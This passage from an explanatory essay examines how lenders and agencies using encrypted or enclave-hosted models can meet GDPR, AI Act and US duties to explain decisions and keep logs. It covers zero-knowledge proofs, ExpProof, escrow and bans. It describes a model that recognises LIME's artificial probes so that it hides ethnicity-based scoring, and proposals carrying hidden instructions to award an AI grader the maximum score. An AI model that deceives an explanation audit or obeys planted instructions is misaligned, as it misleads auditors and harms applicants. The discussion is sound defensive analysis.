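| Duty | Does encryption block it? | Would "we cannot decrypt it" be a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Explain the logic (GDPR) | Only if no one can run or release a counterfactual | Probably not |
| Let a person review the decision (GDPR) | No, because the reviewer can start again from the applicant's documents | No |
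| Keep logs (AI Act) | No, but the logs may be unreadable | Possibly, for a lender that doesn't control them |
| Human oversight (AI Act) | Yes, if staff can't read the output | No, because the system would break the design rules |
| Explain the main elements (AI Act) | Only if no one can identify them | Probably not |
| Give regulators access (AI Act) | Yes, for training data that the provider could never read | Unclear |
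| Give specific reasons (US) | Only if no one can rank the factors | No |

The defence is weak mainly because the lender chose the system. The GDPR makes companies responsible for showing that they comply, so a lender that buys a model it can't explain has arguably broken the law before anyone asks for an explanation. A lender that had arranged never to have the information would be in a worse position than the agency in the Austrian case, which at least had the information and a commercial reason to protect it.

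Article 11 of the GDPR comes closest to such a defence. A company that can show it cannot identify someone in its data doesn't have to answer that person's access request, unless the person supplies information that allows the company to identify them. A scoring company that processes ciphertexts without names might rely on this, but the lender could not, because it knows who applied.

Logs are the main weak point. If they stay inside a supplier's enclave, the lender can plausibly say that they are outside its control and so not covered by its duty to keep logs. The provider has a similar duty with the same limit, so each company might blame the other. Even a lender that keeps six months of encrypted logs can offer an investigator little if the key is gone. Regulators could fix this by stating that a log meets the duty only if a named party can decrypt it.

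A lender may also struggle to explain decisions in time. The GDPR normally allows one month to answer a request, or three if it is complex. The calculation for the loan rule takes only a moment, even on ciphertexts. Explaining one answer from an encrypted language model could take about six weeks at the speeds researchers have measured for Llama-3-8B, and the lender would have to repeat this for every applicant who asked.

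Secrecy can also count against a company in a discrimination case. In 1989 the CJEU considered a pay system at the Danish firm Danfoss that employees could not understand. It ruled that once women showed they earned less on average than men across a relatively large number of employees, the employer had to prove that it was not discriminating. If courts treated unreadable credit models the same way, a lender without the decryption key might lose because it could not produce that proof.

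### One rule for everyone

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Accountable Algorithms* that organisations could prove they had followed a secret rule consistently. They called this procedural regularity. For the loan, it would work as follows:

1. Before taking applications, the lender publishes a commitment to the numbers 0.4, −0.6 and 0.1.
2. For each applicant, it also commits to the figures it used and the result.
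3. It gives the applicant a zero-knowledge proof that the committed rule, applied to those figures, produces that result.
4. The applicant checks the proof and confirms that her figures are correct.

Two neighbours could check that their proofs refer to the same commitment, which would show that the lender used the same rule for both. The lender also couldn't invent a stricter rule after seeing who had applied.

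The method can also cover random choices. Kroll and colleagues discuss the US diversity visa lottery, which gives people from certain countries a chance to immigrate. In 2011 the State Department cancelled the results because a programming error had caused about 90% of the winners to come from the first two days of a month-long registration period. To prevent mistakes and cheating, an agency could commit to a secret number, say 7, before a public draw produces another, say 5. It would then start the lottery from the last digit of their sum, 2. The agency could not steer the result because it chose its number first, and applicants could not predict it because they didn't know the 7.

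A consistent rule can still be a bad one. Suppose the lender subtracts 0.3 points from everyone in a poor neighbourhood. It can commit to that rule, apply it to everyone and give each person a valid proof that it did so. The proof also wouldn't help an applicant who was turned down because of her debt to improve her chances, because it wouldn't show that debt was the reason.

Kroll and colleagues accept that regularity does not make a rule fair. They suggest that an organisation could also prove particular properties of its rule, such as that it ignores a protected characteristic. But someone has to decide which properties matter, and a regulator who can read the rule can decide this better than one who can only check proofs. The method is most useful for catching favouritism and undisclosed changes to the rule, which regulators would otherwise find hard to detect.

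### Proving the explanation

A company could follow its rule and then lie about why it refused someone. CK received information suggesting that her credit was good, which was inconsistent with the refusal. *ExpProof* (2025), by Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, describes a way to prove that an explanation came from the same committed model as the decision.

The system uses a common method called LIME, which makes many small changes to a person's data, runs the model on each version and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to the versions closest to the original. In the loan example, the original score is −0.24. Raising income from 0.5 to 0.6 brings it to −0.20, while cutting debt from 0.9 to 0.8 instead brings it to −0.18. In LIME's formula, debt would therefore count 1.5 times as much as income.

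A dishonest lender could run LIME on a different model, or choose altered versions of the application that give a convenient explanation. ExpProof's zero-knowledge proof covers the model's answers, the random choice of versions and the fitted formula. For small neural networks, producing the proof took at most about a minute and a half and checking it took 0.12 seconds, so a lender could do this for every refusal.

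Like other zero-knowledge proofs, this one doesn't hide the applicant's data from the lender. It also reveals something about the model. With a rule as simple as the one above, explaining a decision would reveal the rule itself.

A more serious problem is that LIME's explanations can be false. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model can learn to recognise the artificial data such methods use. It could score real applicants by ethnicity but artificial ones by debt. LIME would then wrongly attribute the model's decisions to debt, and ExpProof would correctly prove that this explanation came from the committed model. A regulator could catch this by comparing how the model treats real applicants from different groups.

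### Scoring grants inside an enclave

Public agencies have a further reason for secrecy, because applicants who know exactly how a model scores them may write for the model. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a design for agencies that want a language model to help assess research proposals:

1. The agency publishes hashes of the approved model, scoring criteria, prompt and software.
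2. Software outside the enclave hashes the original proposal. It then removes invisible text and other hidden content, hashes the cleaned version and reports anything suspicious, such as an instruction to award the maximum score.
3. The enclave confirms that it has received the cleaned version and runs the model, which gives scores and written reasons.
4. The enclave signs a bundle containing the hashes, its measurement, the time and the output.
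5. The agency adds the bundle to a log that reveals later changes, and a human panel makes the decision.

On appeal, an independent board could use the bundle to check that the agency applied the approved model and criteria to the right proposal and did not change the score afterwards. Bicakci says this check doesn't show that the score was fair or the criteria were good. If the agency also keeps the list of approved hashes, it is partly supervising itself, so Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep it.

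Another weakness of the design is that the cleaning takes place outside the enclave, so an agency could drop a page at that stage and still get a valid signature. The appeal board would have to repeat the cleaning to notice the omission.

An agency might also run the model several times and keep the result it likes. If a weak proposal gets a good score one time in ten, ten attempts give it a 65% chance of at least one good score, and every attempt produces a genuine bundle. The enclave could number its runs, so a missing number would show that the agency had discarded a result.

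An unsuccessful researcher would get more from this design than from a proof of consistency alone, because the bundle includes written reasons. But a language model's stated reasons may not be what determined its score. The human panel should therefore give its own reasons, especially if it mostly follows the model.

### Logs, spare keys, court orders and bans

The cheapest remedy is an encrypted log that an investigator can open. For each decision, the lender could store the applicant's figures, the score and a commitment to the version of the model it used. Giving each record its own key would let an investigator open one without exposing the others. At 32 bytes each, the keys for a million records would take up only 32 megabytes. The lender would also have to keep old versions of the model so that an investigator could check what would have happened if the applicant, who scored −0.24,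 had had less debt.

Six months may be too short a time to keep logs, because someone may suspect discrimination only after hearing how a lender treated other people, perhaps a year later. Regulation B requires US lenders to keep consumer applications and related records for 25 months after notifying the applicant. Twenty-five months would be a better minimum for encrypted logs.

Key escrow means giving a copy of the key to a third party, which releases it under agreed conditions. This protects against loss and against a lender that refuses to cooperate, but it gives thieves and governments another target. It works only if the stored key is the right one. In 1993 the US government promoted the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device whose keys the government would hold in escrow. A year later Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could get around the escrow because the chip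 relied on a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. An escrow agent for a lender should regularly decrypt a sample of real records to check that it holds the right keys. The agent needs only the keys to the logs, so a theft from it would not expose the model's weights.

A court can order decryption without any advance arrangement, if someone still has the key. A US company can't refuse by invoking the right against self-incrimination, because that right belongs to individuals. But lawsuits are slow and expensive, and few people would start one over a phone contract worth 10 euros a month. Court orders are better suited to large discrimination cases, in which one order could decrypt thousands of records.

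The strictest remedy is to ban unreadable models from some decisions. US credit law already comes close, since a lender that can't give specific reasons can't lawfully refuse anyone. Lawmakers could ban a system from credit, welfare benefit and similar decisions if no identified party can explain an individual result. A regulator could test this before the system goes live by submitting a made-up application, such as one with an income of 0.5 and debt of 0.9, and asking the lender to explain the refusal within the legal time limit. A ban on all encryption would go too far, because a refusal can still be explained when an enclave or a quorum protects the applicant's data.
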